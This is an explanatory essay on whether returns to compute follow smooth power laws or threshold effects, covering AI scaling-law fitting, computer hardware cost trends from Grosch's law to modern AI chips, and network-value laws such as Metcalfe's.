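# Returns to compute: smooth scaling laws and threshold effects

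## Power laws, thresholds and how to tell them apart

Returns to compute are the performance gains that come from giving a system more compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. More compute has usually improved performance, in chess programs as well as in the models behind chatbots, but people disagree about whether the gains are smooth or sudden. Some think they follow a smooth curve, so that each tenfold increase in compute brings an improvement of a predictable size. Others think performance improves slowly until compute reaches a critical point and then jumps.

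How far ahead a forecaster can predict depends on whether returns to compute follow a smooth curve or have a threshold. Someone who has measured a smooth curve over a thousandfold range of compute can extend it, with some care, to the next tenfold, but measurements from below a threshold may give no indication of what happens above it. AI developers already stake large sums on the assumption that returns are smooth. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) describes how they fit curves to small, cheap training runs and use them to choose the settings for runs too expensive to repeat.

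### Power laws

Most of these curves are power laws, which have the form y = a·x^b. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, whose size depends on the exponent b. If a system's error falls as compute^−0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. That is a cut of about 21%, regardless of the starting amount of compute. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 1,024.

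Such a curve has diminishing marginal returns, meaning that each extra unit of input achieves less than the one before. If one unit of compute gives an error of 1.00, the next nine units reduce it to 0.79, and the ninety after that reduce it only to 0.63. The blog post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that returns have always diminished, and that people who announce "diminishing returns" in debates about AI usually mean results worse than the known power law predicts.

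Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope b. Log-log plots, on which equal steps along either axis represent equal multiplications, are popular because they show a power law as a straight line. A logarithmic relation is instead straight when only the compute axis is logarithmic, since each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points to the score. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay critical of the enthusiasm for scaling, identifies this pattern in a chart OpenAI published of its o1 model's accuracy on hard school mathematics problems.

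For language models, the error in question is usually the pretraining loss. A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that it better predicts the next token in a huge body of text. The loss measures the model's average error on text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. No model can bring the loss to zero, because human writing is not fully predictable, so researchers commonly add a floor E to the formula: loss = E + A·compute^−α. Formulas like this, which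 predict performance from compute, model size or data, are called scaling laws.

### Resources and time

A power law in resources gives a trend over time only when combined with a plan for how those resources will grow. If compute grows by a factor g each year, an error that falls as compute^−0.1 shrinks by a factor of g^−0.1 each year, which is a steady exponential decline. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group updated in November 2026, puts the growth in compute for training frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, the error in the example falls by about 15% a year and halves every 4.3 years, although each halving requires 1,024 times the compute of the one before.

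Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by a factor of only 1.49 a year since 2023. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

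A trend over time can therefore change even when the underlying relationship between compute and error does not. The leading laboratories have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once they hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the laboratories' compute could grow no faster than that, the error in the example would take 7.6 years to halve instead of 4.3. Someone who plotted error against time might conclude that scaling had stopped working, although a plot of error against compute would show no change.

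Trends over time also reflect algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Two similar trends may therefore have different causes. Forethought treats algorithmic progress as changing the constant in front of the power law but not the exponent.

Economists met the same problem in manufacturing. Wright's law says that a product's unit cost falls as a power law of the total number ever made. Moore's law, in its general form, says that cost falls exponentially with time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, by fitting each formula to the early years of a record and forecasting the later ones. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. They performed similarly because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost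 every case, and when it does, Wright's law also predicts that cost falls exponentially with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that irregular growth in production would make the two laws easier to tell apart, but running totals smooth out the irregularities. It follows that AI forecasters would learn more from a sharp change in spending than from several more years of steady growth.

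### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for at least four different things, and they call for different responses.

The simplest kind is *crossing a bar*, where a smoothly changing quantity passes a fixed level that matters. A child grows a few centimeters a year and one summer is tall enough to ride the roller coaster. The growth chart has no kink that summer, and a stricter height limit would have made the date later. A forecaster who knows where the bar is can read the date off the curve, but often nobody knows where it is.

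A *scoring effect* is a jump that comes from the way results are scored. If a spelling test gives a mark only for a perfect paper, a pupil who learns a few more words each week gets nothing for months and then suddenly gets full marks. Regrading the old papers word by word makes the jump disappear. This test separates scoring effects from bars, because measuring a child's height to the nearest millimeter does not change who is tall enough to ride.

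*Critical mass* is the size above which a process with feedback grows by itself and below which it shrinks or stalls. A single burning log tends to go out, while several logs close together heat one another and keep burning. As in a chain reaction, the outcome depends on the multiplication factor, which is the ratio of each round's activity to the previous round's. At a factor of 0.95, less than 1% of the activity remains after 100 rounds, while at 1.05 it has grown about 130-fold. A small difference in conditions can therefore decide whether the process grows or dies out. The test for critical mass is whether the process keeps growing once outside input stops. An observer can see this kind of threshold approaching by estimating the multiplication factor while it is still below 1 and tracking its rise.

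Water looks much the same at 60°C and 90°C, but at 100°C it boils into steam that takes up more than a thousand times the space. This is a *phase transition*, an abrupt change in how a system works inside. It appears even on continuous measures such as volume, so regrading does not remove it. It differs from critical mass because the change does not keep spreading. Steam at a constant temperature and pressure stays as it is, whereas a fire above its critical mass keeps spreading until it runs out of fuel. The best evidence for a phase transition is a break at the same point in several independent continuous measures, ideally including some of the system's internal workings.

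One system can show more than one of these. For example, a fire may grow quite smoothly after it passes critical mass, and then cross a bar when it reaches the neighbor's fence.

Climate researchers have worked hardest on warning signs. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the subject, defines a tipping point as a critical level of some control variable beyond which a small disturbance causes a large, often irreversible change. This definition covers critical mass and many phase transitions, but not the other two kinds. As a system drifts slowly towards such a point, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, and its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. But the review also describes tipping caused by a random shock, and tipping that happens because conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. A random shock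 can tip a system that has not been drifting, in which case there is no slowing to detect. Detecting slowing also requires observing a system as it recovers from disturbances, and a series of AI models, each trained separately at a different size, offers no obvious equivalent.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, but many other curves are also nearly straight over a limited range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, made this point about a related problem, the distribution of sizes among things such as cities and earthquakes. They generated artificial data with a true exponent of 2.5, fitted straight lines to log-log histograms of it, which is a standard method, and got exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5. They then tested 24 real data sets that other researchers had taken for power laws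 and ruled out a power law for some of them. Their advice to compare the power law with rival curves also applies to curves of performance against compute, although their statistical tests do not carry over directly.

A graph's axes can mislead readers before any fitting starts. Forethought complains that the best-known plots of language-model loss, from 2020, have axes "clipped and rescaled" so that the line runs from one corner to the other. The line's steepness on the page is therefore meaningless. On one of those plots, the loss halves from 6 to 3 as compute increases a millionfold.

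A narrow range of compute is a harder problem, because different curves can fit it almost equally well. In the example above, the error falls from 1.00 to 0.79 over a tenfold increase in compute. Between those two points, a logarithmic curve that passes through both differs from the power law by at most about 0.7%, which ordinary noise would hide. At 1,000 times the starting compute, the power law gives an error of 0.50 and the logarithmic curve 0.38. At 100,000 times, the logarithmic curve predicts an error below zero. Real studies cover wider ranges, though often with little data. Of the 51 papers on scaling that Li and colleagues surveyed, 45 fitted a numerical law. Most of those that gave the number of data points had used fewer than 50, and only 13 papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a fitted law stays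 accurate.

Several alternative shapes are plausible, including the sigmoid, or S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. An accuracy score that follows a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute is almost exactly a power law at its lower end, so early data cannot show where it will flatten. Time trends have the same ambiguity. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curves are compatible with the record of transistor progress that most people read as exponential, and *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long trend in chips as many overlaid S-curves, one per innovation. Extending such a trend assumes that the next innovation will arrive on time.

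Other curves start flat and follow a power law only later. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) calls this common, and the simplest power-law formulas cannot reproduce it. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) proposes a formula that can, by joining several power laws end to end with gentle or sharp joints. The paper reports accurate extrapolations. But with enough segments the formula fits any smooth curve, so a good fit alone proves little. Data from well before a sharp joint also may not show where the joint will be.

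Even with the right formula, a forecaster may not be able to determine its parameters, because a loss curve that falls steeply towards a high floor can pass through the same points as one that falls gently towards a low floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula, a floor plus one power-law term for model size and one for data, to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well, and extrapolated all the fits to 300 times the largest training compute. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Part of that spread arose because a standard fitting procedure had stopped short of the best fit, but better fitting does not always remove it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best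 possible still differed 75-fold.

For some purposes, these factors matter less than their size suggests. On a curve with an exponent of −0.1, a 14-fold disagreement about compute translates to a disagreement of only 23% about the error. Forecasting the loss that a planned run will reach is therefore much more reliable than forecasting the budget needed to reach a chosen loss.

The best available check is to hide some of the data, fit each candidate curve to the rest, and see which one best predicts the hidden part. Nagy and colleagues, in a study of 62 technologies, dropped a formula combining Wright's and Moore's laws because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three.

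Prediction tests cannot settle whether the vertical axis is the right one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares two popular summaries of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), rises roughly in a straight line. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled human needs, rises exponentially. Lewis argues that the two are essentially the same picture with the axis stretched differently, and that neither has units in which one step always means the same amount of ability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly criticizes people who look for speed-ups and inflection points in benchmark scores. Stretching an axis preserves order, so the claim that a program has overtaken the best human player holds on any scale,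 but the claim that progress has doubled its pace depends on which scale is used.

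## Computer hardware: what a unit of cost has bought since the 1950s

Buyers in the 1950s and 1960s argued mostly about whether a large computer gave better value than a small one sold at the same time. Forecasters since then have argued mostly about a separate question, how fast the price of computing falls from year to year.

### Grosch's law

In 1953 the American computer scientist Herbert Grosch proposed that a computer's speed rises with the square of its price, which he called Grosch's law. Twice the money buys four times the speed, so each calculation costs half as much. In a passage quoted in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025), Grosch compared desk calculators, at about four cents per multiplication, with the big machines of the day, which did a million multiplications in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. The big machines were therefore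 100 times cheaper per multiplication. By Grosch's law they should have been 10,000 times faster, which fits if a clerk with a desk calculator did 100 multiplications an hour.

Under such a law, ten companies that each rent a computer together get a tenth of the computing they would get by pooling the same money to rent one larger computer. This was a standard argument for large shared computing centers.

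Kenneth Knight tested Grosch's law in the 1960s on 225 computers available between 1944 and 1963, and then 63 more from 1963 to 1967. He combined about 30 characteristics of each machine into a single figure for operations per second, calculated separately for commercial and scientific work. He compared this with the number of seconds of machine time that a dollar could rent. The law predicts an exponent of 2. For 1950 to 1961, Knight found 2.18 for commercial work and 1.92 for scientific work. His exponents for the mid-1960s were 2.5 and 3.1, so doubling the rent bought roughly six to nine times the speed. Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) refits Knight's published data and gets similar values for the later period. For the early scientific work, however, it gets 3.56 instead of 1.92, and the blogger could not explain the discrepancy.

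All of these exponents imply increasing returns, but it is unclear whether computing power rose faster than the cost of building the machines. Knight's data contain rents, not building costs, and Grosch later said that he had meant the law as a way to price computing services. If manufacturers used the law to set rents, the data would fit it whatever the machines cost to build.

In the 1980s, *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law still held among computers of similar size and power but not between size groups, and *Economies of scale in computing* found no economies of scale at all. By then the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip, was improving faster than the parts inside large machines. According to *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes*, computers with several microprocessors displaced minicomputers (mid-sized machines) around 1990 and mainframes around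 1995. Manufacturers then built even the largest computers by connecting many small ones, so twice the money bought about twice the processors. Bulk discounts and shared fixed costs still favor big buyers, but much less than Grosch's law did. AI data centers are built the same way, so forecasters can usually treat compute as proportional to spending at any given time.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

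Moore's law began as a statement about costs. The cost per component is high when a chip has very few components, because each carries a large share of the chip's fixed cost, and also when it has too many, because more of the chips come out faulty. The cost is lowest at some number in between. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts how Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five values of this number from 1959 to 1964. The number was doubling every 12 months, and in April 1965 Moore projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. Moore (1975) revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, because cleverer circuit design, one source of the earlier gains, had little room left for improvement.

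Our World in Data finds that transistor counts have doubled every two years for more than 50 years, although chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to sustain that pace. A transistor is an electronic switch, and the number of switches doesn't measure a computer's speed or its price-performance, which is speed per dollar. For several decades all three rose together, largely because of a second regularity, Dennard scaling.

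In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion affects its power use. A transistor's switching power is roughly C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. Reducing the transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k divides C and V by k and lets f rise by a factor of k, so power per transistor falls by a factor of k². Because k² times as many transistors then fit in the same area, the chip gives off no more heat. With k = 1.4, a new generation of chips had twice as many transistors and ran 40% faster on the same power.

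This worked only while the voltage could keep falling. A transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold each time engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor turns on by 60 to 100 millivolts. By the mid-2000s leakage made up a large part of a chip's power use, and operating voltages stopped falling much below one volt. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice the transistors gives off twice the heat.

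Manufacturers responded by holding down the clock frequency. Desktop processors had risen from about 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. By 2024 the fastest ran at about 6 gigahertz, whereas the earlier trend would have taken them past 3,000 gigahertz. Single processors still improved, but much more slowly. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to put more processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. Training a language model is mostly matrix multiplication, which can be divided efficiently among thousands of small processing units.

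The end of Dennard scaling was a threshold effect. Leakage current grew smoothly until chips produced more heat than affordable cooling could remove, and growth in processor speed then slowed sharply. Engineers could see the limit coming by measuring leakage, but not by plotting speed alone.

The decline in chip prices may have slowed as well. The economist Kenneth Flamm found evidence of a slowdown for memory chips, for chips that outside factories make to customers' designs, and for Intel's microprocessors. Most of the evidence against a slowdown came from Intel.

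### Time or cumulative production

Wright's law relates falling costs to production instead of time. Its formula is c = B·x^(−w), where c is the cost of a unit, x is the total number ever made, B is a constant and w sets how fast producers learn. If x grows by a factor g every year, then x = x₀·g^t after t years, and c = B·x₀^(−w)·g^(−wt). Cost then falls exponentially with time, as the general form of Moore's law also predicts, which is why Nagy and colleagues could barely tell the two laws apart across 62 technologies.

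AI chips show the same ambiguity. According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 49% a year. These figures fit both Moore's law, with the cost of computing power falling by 33% a year, and Wright's law, with the cost falling by about 26% each time the total computing power ever sold doubles. If sales growth slowed to 25% a year, the cost would still fall by 33% a year under Moore's law, but under Wright's law the decline would eventually slow to about 9% a year. The difference also matters to governments, because subsidizing chip purchases lowers future prices only if increased production reduces them.

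Wright's law contains a feedback loop, since lower costs raise sales and higher sales lower costs. In a simple model, the loop can sustain exponential growth by itself only if w, multiplied by the percentage rise in sales from a 1% price cut, is at least 1. *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* puts the saving at 10% to 15% for each doubling of the number of computers made, which corresponds to a w of 0.15 to 0.23. A 1% price cut would then have to raise sales by more than 4%, a very strong response for any product. Learning of this kind probably cannot sustain exponential growth in computer hardware by itself, and growth has also depended on new processes and designs.

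### What a dollar and a watt buy now

Epoch AI obtains its 49% figure by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A dollar spent on the older H100 bought just 25% more performance in late 2025 than in early 2023, so most gains arrive in steps, one per generation. These steps average out over longer periods. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also a gain of 49% a year.

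*Trends in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, 2015) found that progress in earlier decades was faster in some periods than in others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers Nvidia's data-center chips since 2007. The table shows how long a tenfold gain would take at that paper's annual rate and at Epoch AI's.

| Period | What the dollar buys | Years per tenfold gain | Source |
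|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s to 2015 | Instructions per second | about 5 | AI Impacts |
| 1940s to 2015 | FLOP per second | about 7.7 | AI Impacts |
| About 1990 to 2015 | Either of these | about 4 | AI Impacts |
| About 2007 to 2015 | Peak FLOP per second, or benchmark scores | 10 to 16 | AI Impacts |
| 2007 to 2025 | 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia data-center chips | 6.7 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 2023 to 2025 | Peak performance of AI chips sold | 5.8 | Epoch AI |

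These rates depend heavily on what one counts. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit arithmetic per dollar grew by 41% a year, but memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar grew by only 8%. A program that spends most of its time fetching data has therefore gained far less than the arithmetic figure suggests. They also criticize estimates that count a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. Arithmetic with fewer bits is useful in AI, but counting it this way nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, and designers cannot keep removing bits. Epoch AI's measure accounts for the difference by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each.

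Measuring only arithmetic can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. The agent figure uses an index that includes memory and communication between chips.

Electricity is the other main cost. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the rate in its title, and *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds a similar one, with the energy for a 16-bit operation falling by about 31% a year. The 2026 paper's figures for individual chips suggest that progress has slowed. A trillion operations took 14.1 joules on the P100 in 2016, 1.28 on the A100 in 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 in 2024, an elevenfold improvement in the first four years and a threefold one in the next four. Part of the first improvement came from tensor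 cores, circuits specialized for matrix multiplication that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and that kind of specialization is hard to repeat.

Physical limits may soon slow gains in energy efficiency further. Koomey's law is the observation that the energy efficiency of computers has doubled roughly every 1.57 years since the 1940s. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this trend is flattening as conventional chips approach a floor of around 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation. The B200 uses 440 femtojoules per operation, and at 31% a year it would reach that floor in about four years. The floor is an estimate, and it depends on the type of operation, since lower-precision arithmetic needs less energy.

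*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that designers now value performance per watt above performance per dollar of total cost, because data-center developers struggle to secure enough power. According to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year despite efficiency gains, because developers keep training larger models.

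### Affordability bars

Falling costs have repeatedly opened new uses for computers. Bell's law holds that a new, cheaper class of computer appears about once a decade and creates its own industry, as minicomputers did in the 1960s and personal computers did in the late 1970s. The VisiCalc spreadsheet program, which ran on the Apple II by 1979, gave many small businesses a reason to buy a computer, but they could do so only because the price had come within their budgets. Each buyer's budget sets a threshold, so sales rise gradually as the price falls if budgets vary widely, but jump when the price reaches a limit that many buyers share.

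The threshold a technology must reach can itself change. When microprocessors overtook mainframes, both were improving, but microprocessors were cheaper and improving faster. Their smooth improvement curves crossed, and within about a decade the mainframe industry had lost most of its market. An observer could have used the two growth rates to estimate when the curves would cross, without expecting a sudden change in either curve.

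But the cost curve is not perfectly smooth. Nordhaus, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimates that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. The slower improvement before 2015 and the faster improvement with Blackwell are smaller departures from the trend. All three followed changes in technology and in what buyers chose, rather than spending or compute reaching some critical amount, so a forecaster cannot predict the next one by extending the curve.

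The price of using AI is falling much faster than the cost of hardware. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, so a use that is far too expensive today may be affordable in two or three years.

### The argument from efficiency doublings

To keep reducing loss along a power law, developers must keep multiplying their budgets or make compute cheaper. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) concludes that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling.

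Lu writes the scaling law for loss as L = E + K·C^(−κ), where E is the floor and C is "logical compute", the work a plain version of the model would take without shortcuts such as lower-precision arithmetic. The energy for a training run is C divided by an efficiency term that covers chips, number formats, model design and software. If a developer's power budget stays constant while efficiency doubles β times a year, the total compute after t years is C₀·(1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β·ln 2)), where C₀ is one year's compute at the starting efficiency. Raising the factor multiplying C₀ to the power −κ gives the remaining fraction of the original loss above the floor.

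With Lu's value of 0.063 for κ, ten years at constant efficiency cut the loss above the floor by 14%. The cut is 25% if efficiency doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law, and 31% if it doubles every 16 months. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, uses an exponent of 0.048 and estimates that cutting the whole loss by 32% would take about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law. Without efficiency gains, it would take 3,000 times the hardware, or the same hardware running for about 3,000 years. That version leaves out the floor, so its target might be impossible to reach with any amount of compute.

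The calculation is sound, but the word "requires" is justified only if budgets stay constant, and they have grown enormously. Training compute has doubled roughly 2.3 times a year. At the recent rate, chip price-performance accounts for only about 0.6 of those doublings, and higher spending accounts for most of the rest. Lu's efficiency term is also so broad that almost any progress on a constant budget counts as an efficiency gain, which makes the claim hard to refute. Lu offers no new data to test it.

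If spending stopped growing and chip price-performance rose by 49% a year with no other gains, an error that falls as compute^−0.1 would take about 17 years to halve, compared with 4.3 years at the current growth in training compute. To keep the current pace on a flat budget, developers would need efficiency to double every 5.2 months, about four times as often as chip price-performance does now. Better algorithms, number formats and software would have to make up the difference.

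## Communication networks: Metcalfe's law and critical mass

Doubling the number of users may make a communication network far more than twice as valuable, whereas doubling spending on computing now buys about twice as much computing. A telephone is useless to the only person who owns one and becomes more useful as other people get theirs. Economists call this a network effect, and it is a classic source of critical mass because each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. The size a network needs to reach critical mass depends on how quickly its value grows with size, and the proposed formulas for that growth range from linear to exponential.

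### Counting links and groups

Metcalfe's law holds that a network's value grows as the square of its number of users. Each of n users can contact n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten users form 45 pairs and 20 users form 190. In a large network, doubling the number of users almost exactly quadruples the number of pairs, and also the network's value if every pair is worth the same.

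Robert Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, a technology for connecting nearby computers. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks* (2006), he recalls putting the idea on a slide around 1980 to persuade early customers to try larger networks. The writer George Gilder named the idea Metcalfe's law in 1993.

Metcalfe's law does not fit broadcasting, where viewers only receive. Doubling a television network's audience roughly doubles the network's value, a linear rule known as Sarnoff's law. At the other extreme, Reed (1999), in *That Sneaky Exponential*, argues that networks with mailing lists or chat rooms gain value from groups as well as pairs. Each of n users can be in or out of a group, which gives 2^n combinations. Excluding the empty group and the n groups of one person leaves 2^n − n − 1. Each new user roughly doubles this total, so 10 users can form 1,013 groups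 and 20 users can form more than a million.

Reed writes the value of a network with n members as a·n + b·n² + c·2^n, with one term each for broadcasting, pairs and groups. However small c is, the last term eventually outgrows the others. Reed thinks the early internet developed in the same order as the terms, from remote access to a few shared computers, to email between pairs of people, to discussion groups.

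The value of groups would overtake the value of links implausibly early. Even if a group were worth only a billionth as much as a link between two people, groups would together be worth more than links in a network of 40 people. From then on, each newcomer would nearly double the value of the whole network. Reed replies that people pay for connections they may never use, as they do when they buy a phone that can call only the emergency services. But he accepts that users' total money and attention grow only in proportion to n, which limits what they can pay. The limit on attention also makes it doubtful that nearly all possible groups have any value.

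### Unequal links

Metcalfe's law also assumes that an extra link is worth as much in a huge network as in a small one. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong*, reject this assumption. They rank the people in a user's inbox by how much email each person sends and apply Zipf's law, so that the second person is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The network's value to one user is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus a constant. Summed over all n users, the total value grows roughly as n·log n.

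When a network grows from a thousand users to a million, its value to each user rises a thousandfold under the square law but only roughly doubles under the n log n law.

The two laws also predict different gains from mergers. Under the square law, joining networks of M and N users raises their total value from M² + N² to (M + N)², a gain of 2MN. Two equal networks would double their combined value. Under the n log n law, two networks of a million users each would gain only about 5%. Large networks have often refused to connect to smaller ones, or charged them to connect, which seems odd if the gains are as large as the square law implies. But a large network may also refuse to connect to drive a rival out of business, so this is weak evidence for either law.

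The n log n law depends on an assumption about who joins first. It assumes each user ranks only the people already on the network, so their best contact there always has a value of 1, even when the network is tiny. Suppose instead that each user ranks everyone in the country, and that people join in random order. When 1% of the country has joined, a user can expect to find 1% of the total value of their contacts on the network. The value per user is then proportional to n, and the network's total value grows as n², even though the links are very unequal. In practice, people tend to join alongside friends and colleagues, so real growth probably falls somewhere between the two laws.

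### The break-even size

Suppose it costs c to connect each user, and a network of n users has value k·n². The network breaks even when k·n² = c·n, which gives n = c/k. If c/k is 10, the network needs 10 users to break even. If the value is k·n·ln n instead, the network breaks even when ln n = c/k, and the same ratio of 10 requires e^10, or about 22,000 users.

| c/k | Users needed if value is k·n² | Users needed if value is k·n·ln n |
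|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | about 485 million |
| 10 | 10 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 5 | about 150 |
| 2 | 2 | about 7 |

The constant k does not mean quite the same thing in the two formulas, so the table illustrates only how much the shape of the curve matters. Both value curves are smooth, and the break-even point is where value overtakes cost. Under the n log n law, a forecaster would need to know the costs very precisely to predict that point, because raising c/k from 10 to 11 raises it from about 22,000 users to about 60,000.

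Falling hardware prices lower the break-even size. Metcalfe sold his first Ethernet card for $5,000 in 1980, and by 1982 the price was $1,000. If c/k fell from 10 to 2 as a result, the break-even size would fall from 10 users to 2 under the square law, and from 22,000 to 7 under the n log n law. Metcalfe combines his law with Moore's law to conclude that the break-even size halves every two years, or faster if connections also become more useful. Early Ethernet users could share printers and disks and send email, and by 2006 users also had the web.

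### Adoption with feedback

Metcalfe calls the break-even size "critical mass", but a network whose value exceeds its cost may still fail to grow. People decide separately whether to join, and each decision depends on how many others have already joined. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, analyzed this problem for telephone service in 1974.

In a simple version of his model, membership becomes more valuable as more people join, which can lead others to join. If a fraction n of the population has joined, each person values membership at w·n, where w measures how much that person cares about communicating and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population. A person joins if w·n is greater than the price, p. In equilibrium, the least keen member has w = 1 − n and is only just willing to pay, so n(1 − n) = p.

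At a price of 0.16, this equation has two solutions, 20% and 80%. An empty network is also an equilibrium, since nobody wants to be the only member. Suppose a promotion signs up 25% of the population. Membership is then worth the price to everyone with w above 0.64, or 36% of people. Once they have joined, it is worth the price to 56%, then 71%, and membership approaches 80%. If the promotion had signed up only 15%, even the keenest person would have valued membership at 0.15, less than the price, and everyone would have left. The critical mass is 20%, because a network that starts above that level grows to 80% without further help, while one that starts below it loses all its members.

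A lower price makes the critical mass smaller. At a price of 0.09, the critical mass is 10%, and a network that passes it grows to 90%. A network that is already large can therefore survive a price rise that would have made most promotions fail. As the price rises to 0.25, membership declines smoothly from 80% to 50%. Above 0.25, the equation has no solution and the network collapses.

The smallest stable network in this example has half the population as members. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, call this kind of minimum the "critical mass", the smallest network that can be sustained in equilibrium given an industry's costs and market structure. They later applied the idea to fax machines in the United States, where sales took off in the 1980s after a period of falling prices. The takeoff alone does not prove there was a critical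 mass, because falling prices also increase sales of products without network effects. Sales that kept growing after prices stopped falling would be better evidence.

This model lets a forecaster work out how large a push the network needs, but not when somebody will provide it. Real networks also rarely need a fifth of a country to join at once. Metcalfe points out that each group with a shared interest has its own critical mass. A firm may find a fax machine worth buying once its five main suppliers have one, even if hardly anyone else does. A national network can therefore grow fairly smoothly as many small groups pass their thresholds at different times.

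### Tests on Facebook and Tencent

Metcalfe wrote in 2006 that his law "has never been evaluated numerically, certainly not by me". In 2013 he tested it against Facebook's first ten years, using monthly active users as n and annual revenue as value, and found a good fit. In *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (2015), Zhang, Liu and Xu extended the test to Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging services QQ and WeChat. They compared linear, n log n, square and exponential laws, and Metcalfe's square law fitted both companies best by a wide margin.

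A few more years of data changed the result. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, also tried the third and fourth powers of n. The table gives each fit's typical error as a percentage of the gap between the company's lowest and highest annual revenue.

| Revenue proportional to | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 14.8% | 16.9% |
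| n log n | 14.3% | 16.4% |
| n² | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| n³ | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| n⁴ | 6.8% | 7.7% |

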